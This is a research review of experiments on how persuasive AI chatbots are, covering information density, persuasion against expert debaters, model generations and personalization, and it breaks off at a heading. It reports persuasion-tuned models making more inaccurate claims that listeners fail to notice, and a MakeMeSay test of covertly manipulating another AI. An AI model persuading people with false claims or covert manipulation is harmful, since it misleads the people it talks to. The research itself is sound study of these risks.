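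The mechanism also seems to apply to opinions but not to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask nearly 15,000 British adults to support and sign real petitions. In the first experiment, an information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did no better at getting people to sign. In the second, it raised the signing rate the least of eight strategies, by 16.2 percentage points compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined them all. A ranking of models or prompts by how far they shift opinion may therefore be a poor guide to which would get people to act.

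### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, but the fact-checkers saw messages from only one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the team counted as accurate.

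Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the others. The information prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims, from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. The newer GPT-4o was 3.50pp more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5pp lower. In the open models, the reward model lowered the accurate share by 2.22pp, while supervised fine-tuning, which had no reliable effect on persuasion, raised it by 4.89pp.

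The team also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training should persuade best. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9pp, and by 26.5pp among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in a typical condition.

The evidence favours the view that false claims are a side effect of making many claims, rather than what persuades people. Across the conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict extra persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims. When the team told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it became slightly less persuasive, though not significantly. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only about 2.5 percentage points.

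AISI suggests that a model trying to make many claims runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker or false ones. Participants had trouble noticing false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The experiments thus give no sign that listeners penalise a persuader for inaccurate claims, so a developer who trained a model only to change opinions would have little reason to make it accurate.

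### Is access to facts a general capability?

If models persuade by supplying facts, persuasion may rise with general capability even if developers never train a model to persuade. A model has to learn facts before it can use them, and many benchmarks test factual knowledge.

Some of the results support this view. Among the open models with the same post-training, larger ones made more accurate claims. The information prompt also helped GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o more than it helped the older GPT-4o, and increased their number of claims by more, since an instruction to cite evidence is most useful to a model that has plenty of it.

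But a model can make more claims without knowing more. The same version of GPT-4o, with the same knowledge, made more than twice as many claims under the information prompt as under the others. The count also includes false claims, which a model can produce without any knowledge. More than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about the same as for Llama 3.1 8B, although GPT-4.5 probably took nearly 300 times as much compute to train. GPT-3.5, an older and much smaller commercial model, was about 13 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4.5.

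Knowing facts is therefore different from reciting many of them. Knowledge is part of general capability and tends to increase with more pre-training text and compute. The number of facts a model recites depends heavily on its post-training and instructions, and a one-line prompt can change it. Most of the evidence in the British experiments concerns the number of claims, which the team could change directly.

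Newer models may state more facts without being told to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the 0.70 in the British experiments, with the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same positions. The most likely reason is that the chatbot was newer, but nobody ran the two models side by side, and the 0.70 is an average that includes much weaker models. Even a controlled comparison would not show whether the newer model knows more or was trained to write denser replies.

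A better test would have models of very different sizes make the same number of claims in each conversation, say 15, and compare how much they changed opinions. If the larger models still did better, their knowledge or choice of facts would be giving them an advantage that prompting can't supply. If all the models did equally well, a model would need only enough knowledge to fill a conversation, and further gains in general capability would add little to its persuasiveness.

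## Are newer frontier models more persuasive than older ones?

The newest models in the British experiments were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Between July and November 2025, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a model with much higher benchmark scores. If persuasiveness rises with general capability, these models should also change more minds. In Anthropic's 2024 comparison, each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last, but the comparison covered only one company's models and only short written arguments. Chen and colleagues at Yale tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people, about 13,000 of whom talked with a chatbot.

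### Two experiments with seven models

The first experiment ran in August 2025 with 12,988 people and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The chatbots argued against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The control group mostly watched a 30-second video on an unrelated subject. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the participant typed 68 words and the chatbot 614. The survey moved people on after 500 seconds.

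The second experiment, with 6,157 people, followed in early November. Chen and colleagues replaced three of the models with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, and kept Grok 4. They also changed the task so that everyone had to take a side on the policy before the chatbot argued for the other side.

The main figures are percentage-point differences from the control group in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. In August, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect on both issues, with 22.4 points on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. Grok 4 had the smallest effect on tuition (18.8), and GPT-4.1 had the smallest on the minimum wage (11.7). In November, the average effects across issues and sides were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4.

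The effects behind these averages varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 31.4 percentage points of opponents towards lower tuition for immigrants, but only 7.1 percentage points of supporters away from it. The subject and the audience therefore mattered more than the choice of model. Claude's lead also depends on the measure. On the original five-point scale, which counts a move from strong to mild disagreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.58 of a point and GPT-5 0.56, practically a tie. Grok 4 was last on that scale too, with 0.41.

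### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

In the first experiment, 954 people watched a 43-second video in which a person argued for the tuition policy. The video raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the four chatbots, and even Grok 4 did better than the video.

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the video, so Chen and colleagues borrowed a figure from their earlier study, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. That study's participants differed somewhat in politics and age, so the team reweighted the result to match the new sample, which lowered it to 5.9. The chatbots averaged 13.6, a lead of 7.7 points with the reweighting and 3.9 without it. Reweighting tends to make an estimate less certain, but here the reported standard error fell by half, which is another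 reason to rely more on the tuition result.

Both comparisons set a short video against a much longer exchange. A speaker says roughly 100 words in 43 seconds, while the chatbots wrote about 600 and could answer each objection as it came up. The comparisons may be useful to a campaign choosing between an advertisement and a chatbot, provided that voters would finish the chat without being paid. But they can't show how much of the chatbots' advantage comes from the model's skill and how much from the length and format. Separating these would require a person to hold the same typed conversation, as in the experiments with trained human persuaders.

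Much of the argument that models have improved also depends on comparisons with campaign advertisements. In the earlier study, Chen's group tested an older Claude model against them and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. In the later study, newer models were clearly more persuasive than the advertisements. But the two studies used different samples, and the later one did not include an older model.

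### Grok 4 as a yardstick

Grok 4 allows a better comparison between generations, because Chen and colleagues tested it both times. Any difference between the August and November samples should affect Grok 4 as well as its rivals, so each company's lead over Grok 4 can be compared across the two dates. The arguments for lower tuition and against a higher minimum wage appeared in both experiments. Subtracting Grok 4's effect from each rival's gives these leads, in percentage points:

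| Company and models | Tuition, August | Tuition, November | Minimum wage, August | Minimum wage, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | +3.6 | +12.3 | +3.2 | +6.0 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3) | +2.1 | +6.1 | +1.4 | +3.2 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | +0.2 | +3.4 | −1.0 | +3.8 |

All six leads grew, by about four points on average. This is the most direct sign in the data that the newer models are more persuasive than the ones they replaced.

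This is still only modest evidence. Each change has a margin of error of several points, and only Claude's change on tuition is well outside it. All six changes also rely on the same Grok 4 results, so an unluckily low score for Grok 4 in November would have raised every lead on that issue. In August, unlike in November, the chatbots also talked to people who already agreed with them, whom the main measure can't record as persuaded. That could have narrowed the gaps between the models' scores, although Grok 4's effect hardly changed on tuition (18.8 points, then 19.1) and fell on the minimum wage. Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line, so Google's gain may partly reflect a move to a bigger type of model.

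### Did general capability drive the rise?

Even if every company's newer model is more persuasive, general capability may not be the cause, because companies also change their post-training between versions. OpenAI apparently did so between the two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments.

A persuasiveness ranking of models from different companies could help show a link with general capability if it matched their ranking on general benchmarks. Chen and colleagues don't test this. In their introduction, they praise Grok 4 for its knowledge, GPT-5 for mathematics and coding among other subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for coding and computer use, but they give no single benchmark for all seven models. Grok 4 ranked low in persuasiveness, although xAI reported a score of 50.7% for it on the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. This doesn't disprove a general link, since one model can fall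 below a trend, but it shows that a high score on such an exam is not enough for a high persuasiveness rank.

The causal claim could still hold if capability sets what a model can do and post-training determines how much of that appears in an ordinary conversation. Grok 4 would then have unused persuasive skill. This is plausible, and the experiments provide some evidence for it, because the same model could be far more or less persuasive depending on its instructions.

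### A prompt that helped Claude and hurt GPT

Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade. The other half received the information prompt, in the same wording that had worked best in Britain. The results, in percentage points and averaged over the issues, were:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
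| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 |

On average across models, the information prompt made no reliable difference, but it cut GPT-5's persuasive effect almost in half. That 9.4-point drop is larger than the 6.9-point gap between the best and worst models in November. GPT-5 with the plain prompt did as well as Claude with the information prompt. Claude ranked first overall because the ranking averages over both prompts, including the one that made GPT-5 less persuasive. Someone who tried a few prompts and kept the best would get about the same persuasion from either model.

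On the five-point scale, which is closer to the 0–100 scale used in Britain, only the GPT results conflict with the British ones. The information prompt raised the effect for the Claude, Gemini and Grok models in both experiments, and only the GPT models became less persuasive. Yet the same prompt had made earlier GPT models more persuasive in Britain, with GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o gaining more than most. Either something changed between those models and GPT-4.1, or the prompt works differently on these two American issues than on the 707 British ones. Chen and colleagues favour the first explanation but acknowledge that it is speculative.

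To look for the cause, they had GPT-5 mini read batches of conversations and suggest what made some more persuasive than others. They drew up ten strategies from its answers, and GPT-5.2 rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each appeared in 4,790 conversations from November. As a check, a research assistant rated 100 conversations, and those ratings correlated positively with GPT-5.2's on every strategy, though agreement was lower on a few, such as hedging.

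With the plain prompt, GPT-5 asked people about their own situation (an average rating of 4.0) and urged them to act, for example by calling their representative, more than any other model did. The information prompt raised its use of named sources and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8, but its rating for personal questions fell to 2.8 and its rating for hedging rose from 3.1 to 3.6, the highest of any model. Claude also cited far more evidence under the information prompt (2.3 to 4.6), but it kept asking questions and hedged much less. The instruction seems to have made GPT-5 write cautious briefings instead of holding a conversation. If so, the way it followed the instruction hurt its persuasiveness, rather than a lack of facts.

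The ratings of single conversations are harder to interpret. Each extra point for urging action was associated with a 0.38-point larger shift on the five-point scale, and each extra point for arguing against the participant with a 0.33-point smaller one. Citing evidence had almost no association with the shift (0.007). But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the person has started to agree, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps objecting, so the shift in opinion may cause the strategy. The result for evidence also doesn't refute the information-density explanation from Britain. Under the information prompt, the average rating for evidence was above 4.5 for three of the four models, and ratings that close to the maximum can't distinguish a conversation with ten claims from one with twenty-five.

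### What the meta-analysis can settle

Pooling many studies could, in principle, make comparisons between model generations less dependent on two policies and a few prompts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025, found no significant difference between groups of models. This provides little evidence about differences between generations, and the small number of studies is only one reason.

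The paper combines seven studies with 17,422 participants. Each study compared a model with human persuaders, and overall the two were about equally persuasive, with a gap of 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09). Comparing model generations on this measure therefore shows whether newer models outperformed humans by more than older models did. The human side ranged from ordinary survey participants to existing propaganda, so a newer model could be more persuasive than an older one and still show no gain if it was compared with more persuasive human material.

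The seven studies supplied twelve results: five for the GPT-3 group (from three studies), four for the GPT-4 group (from two) and three for the Claude group (from two). The Claude group's advantage over humans was 0.10 standard deviations smaller than the GPT-4 group's, with an interval from 0.30 smaller to 0.10 larger. In the British petition experiments, an information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, so the data are consistent with a gap between generations as large as that prompt's whole effect.

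The deeper problem is that model and format changed together, and more studies of the same kind wouldn't fix that. All five GPT-3 results come from single written messages, and all three Claude results come from conversations. Only the GPT-4 group has both, and its single messages are about health while its conversations are about politics. Adjusting for format and subject at once put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4 by 0.22 standard deviations and Claude behind it by 0.24. Taken at face value, this would mean that newer models do worse against human persuaders. The paper warns against this reading because the analysis estimates six quantities from twelve results and probably fits noise.

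Nearly half of the meta-analysis's participants (8,411) come from the earlier study by Chen's group, which found a Claude model no better than campaign advertisements. The literature search ended in May 2025, before the release of any model in the November experiment. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't contradict the newer experiments, which suggest a rise in persuasiveness after early 2025. It covers only models up to that point and can't rank them.

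### What developers measured, and what OpenAI dropped

Model developers could compare generations far more easily than outsiders can, because they have every version and can give each the same test. OpenAI once committed to something close to this. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for judging dangerous capabilities before a release, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous operation.

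In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest and most knowledgeable model yet. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "medium" on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Models still rated above medium after safeguards could not go on sale. One test, MakeMeSay, measures whether a model can get another AI to say a secret codeword without that AI noticing the manipulation. According to a blog post by Schmalbach, a software developer, GPT-4.5 succeeded in 72% of attempts, more than any other model in the comparison.

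That score fits the idea that larger models are better at manipulation, since GPT-4.5 was mainly a larger pre-trained model, but the test measured manipulation of a chatbot rather than a person. When Anthropic had models judge how persuasive arguments were in 2024, the scores did not match people's reactions well. One suggested reason was that models tend to agree too readily with whatever argument they read. A rising score on MakeMeSay could therefore mean that models are getting better at manipulating people, or only at manipulating chatbots. A four-step risk rating is also too coarse to show growth, because a model can improve a good deal and stay at "medium".

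On 15 April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI now tracks only capabilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI removed persuasion because it judged that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions.

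The decision makes some sense by the framework's own criteria. A ten-point shift in opinion after a chat does not kill anyone, and a campaign can respond to it. Critics questioned those criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that persuasion had not even become a research category, the list for risks that OpenAI still wants to understand better. He had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version, and said that comparable frameworks at other companies lacked it. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

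OpenAI says it continues to study the persuasive capabilities of its models, but it is no longer committed to publishing the results. Under its framework, OpenAI promises capability results for each tracked category with every major release, and persuasion is no longer a tracked category. It released GPT-5 four months after this change.

Outside researchers have also tracked models' willingness to persuade across generations. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated their Attempt to Persuade Eval on newer models. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as radicalization, whereas Gemini 3 Pro accepted nearly every request. In the November experiment, which covered ordinary policies, only one chatbot out of thousands, a Claude, declined to take a side. The GPT and Claude lines thus became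 less willing to argue for extreme causes while their persuasive effect on ordinary politics seems to have grown.

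## Why do current models out-persuade expert humans?

Comparing a chatbot with a person typing in the same chat window is fairer than comparing it with a campaign video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four preregistered experiments that made this comparison between October 2025 and May 2026. Across 18,978 conversations, 295 human persuaders and six AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people. Kobi Hackenburg, who had also led the British experiments, led the team, which released the results in June 2026 and a revised version in November.

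The first three experiments measured opinions. Each participant answered three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100, about one of ten British policy positions. Every position included a drawback. For example, one was that Britain should keep the monarchy despite its cost to taxpayers and the lack of an elected head of state. The website then immediately matched the participant with a human persuader or an AI, without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and typically lasted 14 minutes, and then everyone answered the three questions again. All the AI models had the information prompt from the earlier British experiments.

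### The human side

The team recruited four kinds of human persuader. The weakest were 132 ordinary British adults from Prolific. The team paid them £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus for the top tenth.

The team held a tournament to find talented amateurs. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people tried to persuade strangers in 9,475 conversations, and the best in each round advanced. The team invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI, and 87 took part. They competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000 and earned an average bonus of about £8 per conversation, which increased with their persuasiveness relative to the AI's.

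The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time, and the same prizes and kind of bonus as the tournament winners. They also voted for the ten positions they expected to argue best, and all the other human groups had to argue those positions.

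For the third experiment, the team hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. A typical canvasser had held around 10,000 such conversations.

The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary adults | None | 4.7pp | 8.2pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2pp | 5.6pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
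| 19 professional canvassers | Positions a week ahead | 6.9pp | 5.9pp (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3pp | 4.6pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7pp | 4.1pp (2.5 to 5.7) |

Skill and preparation helped the humans, since the coached debaters had about twice the effect of the ordinary adults. The AI's lead held on all ten positions, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

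An average can hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the team also estimated each person's own effect. None of the 318 estimates, which count the coached debaters twice, was higher than the AI's average. The highest, from a coached debater, was 9.9pp, 4.0 points below the AI. Because a dozen or so conversations per person give noisy results, the method pulls each estimate towards the group average, which could hide a rare exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 were significantly above the AI, but chance alone would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI.

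### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have improved by studying programs that beat them, and in the second experiment the team gave the debaters the same opportunity. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, read its instructions, and reviewed their own earlier conversations, which the team had marked with how much each listener's opinion had changed. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a transcript.

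After coaching, the debaters copied the AI's habits, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could be due to chance. In an analysis that combines both experiments, the AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. The debaters' gain accounts for about half of that drop, which implies that the AI did slightly worse the second time.

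### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, including the time to read and think. The AI's reply averaged 294 words and started to arrive in under a second. The team suspected that this difference, which they call throughput, gave the AI its advantage.

To test this, they added a slowed AI to the second experiment. The website held back each of its replies for about 92 seconds, varying the delay at random, and the prompt asked for short messages, with a target average of 51 words. Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the team corrected the limit daily:

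new limit = (target − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

For example, if half of the conversations were finished and the messages so far averaged 60 words, the next limit would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. Overlong messages early on led to shorter ones later, and the overall average ended up close to the target.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The same models without the restrictions beat the slowed AI by 4.2 points.

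Conversations with the slowed AI lasted about as many turns as those with the unrestricted one (6.4 and 6.5), so longer conversations don't explain the difference. The coached debaters averaged 4.7 turns. Multiplying turns by words per turn gives roughly 330 words per conversation for the slowed AI, 290 for the coached debaters and 1,900 for the unrestricted AI. The slowed AI and the coached debaters, who are among the world's best, therefore changed opinions by about the same amount with about the same number of words. The experiment gives no sign that the AI's rhetoric is better than an expert's, word for word, although an advantage of about a point would fit within the interval.

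At equal length, though, the AI still seems more persuasive than most people. It matched the coached debaters, with an effect of about 9.7 percentage points, twice that of the ordinary adults and 2.5 points above that of the tournament winners. These comparisons span two experiments, but both used the same positions and control condition. The AI's skill is therefore at the level of a champion debater, and its speed gives it a further advantage.

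The slowed condition changed both length and delay, so it can't show which mattered. Length seems more likely to be the cause, because a person who waits 90 seconds for a long, well-argued reply still gets to read it. Testing an AI that writes 294 words after a long pause would settle the question.

The chat rules also made the humans' slowness matter more. The team disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. The revised paper acknowledges that this may have made them slower than in settings where they could paste prepared answers. A campaign worker with a file of good paragraphs might close part of the gap, but the experiments didn't test this.

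### What the extra words contain

If the additional words matter because they carry information, slowing the AI should mainly have made it seem less informative. Participants' ratings fit this. They rated the slowed AI, which sent shorter messages, about 11.8 points lower than the unrestricted one on the strength of its arguments, and about the same amount lower on how much they felt they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell less, by 6 to 7 points, and the slowed AI seemed 7.5 points more human.

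The team also measured information density, as in the earlier British experiments. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. When the team controlled for the number of claims in individual conversations, the difference between humans and AI became too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead was also larger among people who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed), which makes sense if the AI persuades partly by supplying facts they hadn't heard.

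One comparison fits this explanation less well. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims, a 54% rise, so they must have ended up with four or five per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, though it should have been several points ahead if only the number of claims mattered. Including the slowed AI in the team's model shifts the estimate to favour humans by 1.4 points at an equal number of claims, but this result narrowly misses statistical significance. Debaters may choose their facts better, or they may persuade with reasoning and examples that contain nothing to fact-check. Either would mean that the AI persuades less per claim and compensates by making more claims.

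The logarithmic relationship between claims and persuasion also implies diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with 4.2 more points of persuasion. On the same curve, another 4.2 points would take more than 110 claims, in a conversation that most people finish in 14 minutes. Reading 1,900 words already takes an adult around eight minutes, so a faster or more knowledgeable model would soon be limited by how fast people read.

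### Is speed part of general capability?

How fast a model writes has little to do with how well it does on mathematics or programming tests. Even a tiny open model can produce 300 words in seconds. Long before 2025, chatbots could therefore have had the part of AI's advantage that comes from producing text quickly, provided that what they wrote was relevant.

General capability matters here because the AI had to make around 37 checkable claims that were relevant to a particular British policy and to what the other person had just typed. The weakest models in the 2024 single-message experiment sometimes failed to argue for the assigned side at all, so writing more would only have added nonsense.

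Older results also suggest some improvement in persuasiveness per word. With 250-word arguments, Anthropic's best model of early 2024 only matched ordinary human writers, while the slowed AI in the second experiment did as well as champions at a similar total length. This is only weak evidence because the two studies differ in format, country and scale. A direct test would compare models of very different capability in both the slowed and unrestricted versions of the chat. Slowing the models should shrink the gap between strong and weak ones if capability mainly helps a model fill long replies with facts, but the gap should remain if capability mainly improves what a model says.

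### Did later models do better?

The six models were ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The oldest line, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The paper calls Claude Opus 4.6 the "consistently best-performing model". In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) lists the two Opus models as the strongest persuaders, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

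The newer Claude was more persuasive than the older one, but release date and general capability don't explain the rest of the order. Claude Opus 4.1 was more persuasive than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI released GPT-5.4 months later, in March 2026. GPT-5.4 also scores higher on Epoch AI's measure of general capability, which combines many benchmarks into one score (about 156, versus 144 for Opus 4.1).

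The prompt could be part of the reason. Every model had the information prompt, which Chen and colleagues had found made Claude more persuasive and GPT models less so. GPT-5.4 might have ranked higher with an instruction that suited it better. Epoch AI also scored GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, which lets the model work through a problem at length before it answers. The AI replies in the first experiment began in under a second, which leaves almost no time for this. If the chats with GPT-5.4 ran the same way, much of the ability that its benchmark score reflects went unused.

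The experiments also allow a rough comparison between model generations. The first two took place mostly in late 2025, before GPT-5.4 existed, so the newest models were probably used only in the third, in spring 2026. If persuasion had risen sharply with each generation, the AI's effect should have been clearly larger in that experiment, but the team found no meaningful difference between the three. This is evidence against a steep rise over those months, and it is hard to reconcile with the growing leads over Grok 4 in the American experiments. It doesn't show that newer models have no advantage, because the mix of companies changed along with the dates and the AI may already have been near the point where more facts stop helping.

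### Asking for money

People can change their answers on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested persuasion with real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what individual donations achieve.

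The June version of the paper reported that the AI raised 10.8 pence more per participant than the canvassers, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. The revised version reports a lead of 14.7 pence and describes the AI as more than three times as effective. In the June figures, the AI persuaded more people to give and got larger sums from those who gave.

It is less clear that throughput explains the donation result, because the team didn't test a slowed AI on donations. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations the team asked about. The gap was widest for helping people form a specific plan to give (15.0 points), followed by building up from small commitments to larger ones (12.6) and giving information about a donation's impact (10.3), which was the only strategy in the AI's instructions. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation,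 and those who had just decided to give generously may have rated everything their partner did more favorably. Still, the ratings don't suggest that the AI's advantage came from facts alone. In the earlier petition experiments, a plain information prompt was also poor at getting people to act.

### Outside the experiment

All the conversations were typed, which favors an AI that can write almost instantly. In a spoken conversation, the AI could talk only about as fast as its listener can follow, and a person can talk just as fast. If the AI's advantage comes mainly from how quickly it produces text, most of that advantage should disappear in speech. In face-to-face conversation, people also respond to a persuader's manner and standing. The revised paper leaves face-to-face persuasion for future work. It also notes that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already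 knows and trusts.

The participants were paid British adults who had agreed in advance to a conversation about one of ten issues. Few voters would spend 14 minutes typing to a campaign's chatbot for free. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that AI systems can persuade people but argues that turning this ability into real-world influence may be harder. The team also note that, across digital content, how many people see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

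The effects also faded. In September 2026 the team surveyed the participants again, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and about 5 months after the others. The AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk considerably, and the team could no longer detect any effect on donations when it gave people a new £1 to share. In the earlier British experiments, GPT-4o's effect had shrunk by more than half after one month, so opinions seem to keep drifting back well after the first month. The team had not planned the follow-up when it ran the experiments. The surveys also don't show what would happen to people who talk with an AI every week, as many chatbot users now do.

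## Does knowing about the person make a model more persuasive?

In the contests with human experts, each persuader argued with a stranger. Someone who knew the listener's job, politics and worries might choose better arguments. Political campaigns have long tried to do this, a practice called microtargeting. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for the 2016 Trump campaign and boasted that it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) say in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* that the firm most likely exaggerated.

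Language models revived the worry because they can write a different message for every voter at almost no cost. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, divide tailoring a message into two steps: working out a person's psychological profile and writing a message that fits it. Algorithms could already do the first step from people's online behaviour, but before language models the second took human writers.

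The fear is that personal data multiplies a model's persuasive skill. A more capable model would then argue better and also make better use of what it knows about the listener, so experiments with strangers would understate how fast persuasion rises with capability. Testing this idea means keeping apart three abilities that people often lump together as personalization:

- **Using supplied data.** Someone gives the model facts about the person, such as their age, party or personality test results, and the model writes to fit.
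- **Inferring traits.** The model, or another program, works out such facts from what the person has written, read or liked.
- **Adapting in conversation.** The model responds to what the person says as the exchange goes on.

### What a profile adds to a conversation

Most experiments have tested the effect of giving the model information about the person. In the largest, run in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied whether the system had information about the participant. In the first experiment, the prompt included the participant's starting opinion on a 0–100 scale and their written explanation of it. In the second, the team fine-tuned models on past conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinion, explanation and nine more facts, including age, party, political knowledge and how important they found the issue. In the second and third experiments, the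 reward model also used this information to choose among possible replies.

Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for each method and in each experiment, and never exceeded 1 point. For a model with a persuasive effect of 8 to 11 points, that is an improvement of about 4 to 5%. The overall trend line for scale predicts the same gain from slightly less than doubling the compute (10^(0.43 ÷ 1.59) ≈ 1.9). The information prompt added about five times as much as personal data.

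The models without personal data still learned something about the participants from their replies, however. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which may be much less than the total value of knowing the person. For example, a participant who cares about hospital waiting times will probably mention them early on, and a model without a profile can then use that fact too.

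It is hard to tell how much this kind of adaptation contributes. Conversations moved opinion about three points further than single messages, but they also contained far more text and more facts. The deep canvassing and moral reframing prompts, which tell the model to adapt its approach to the listener, did worse than the basic prompt. But in the American experiments, GPT-5 became much less persuasive under a prompt that, among other changes, made it ask fewer personal questions.

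### Tailored messages from GPT-4

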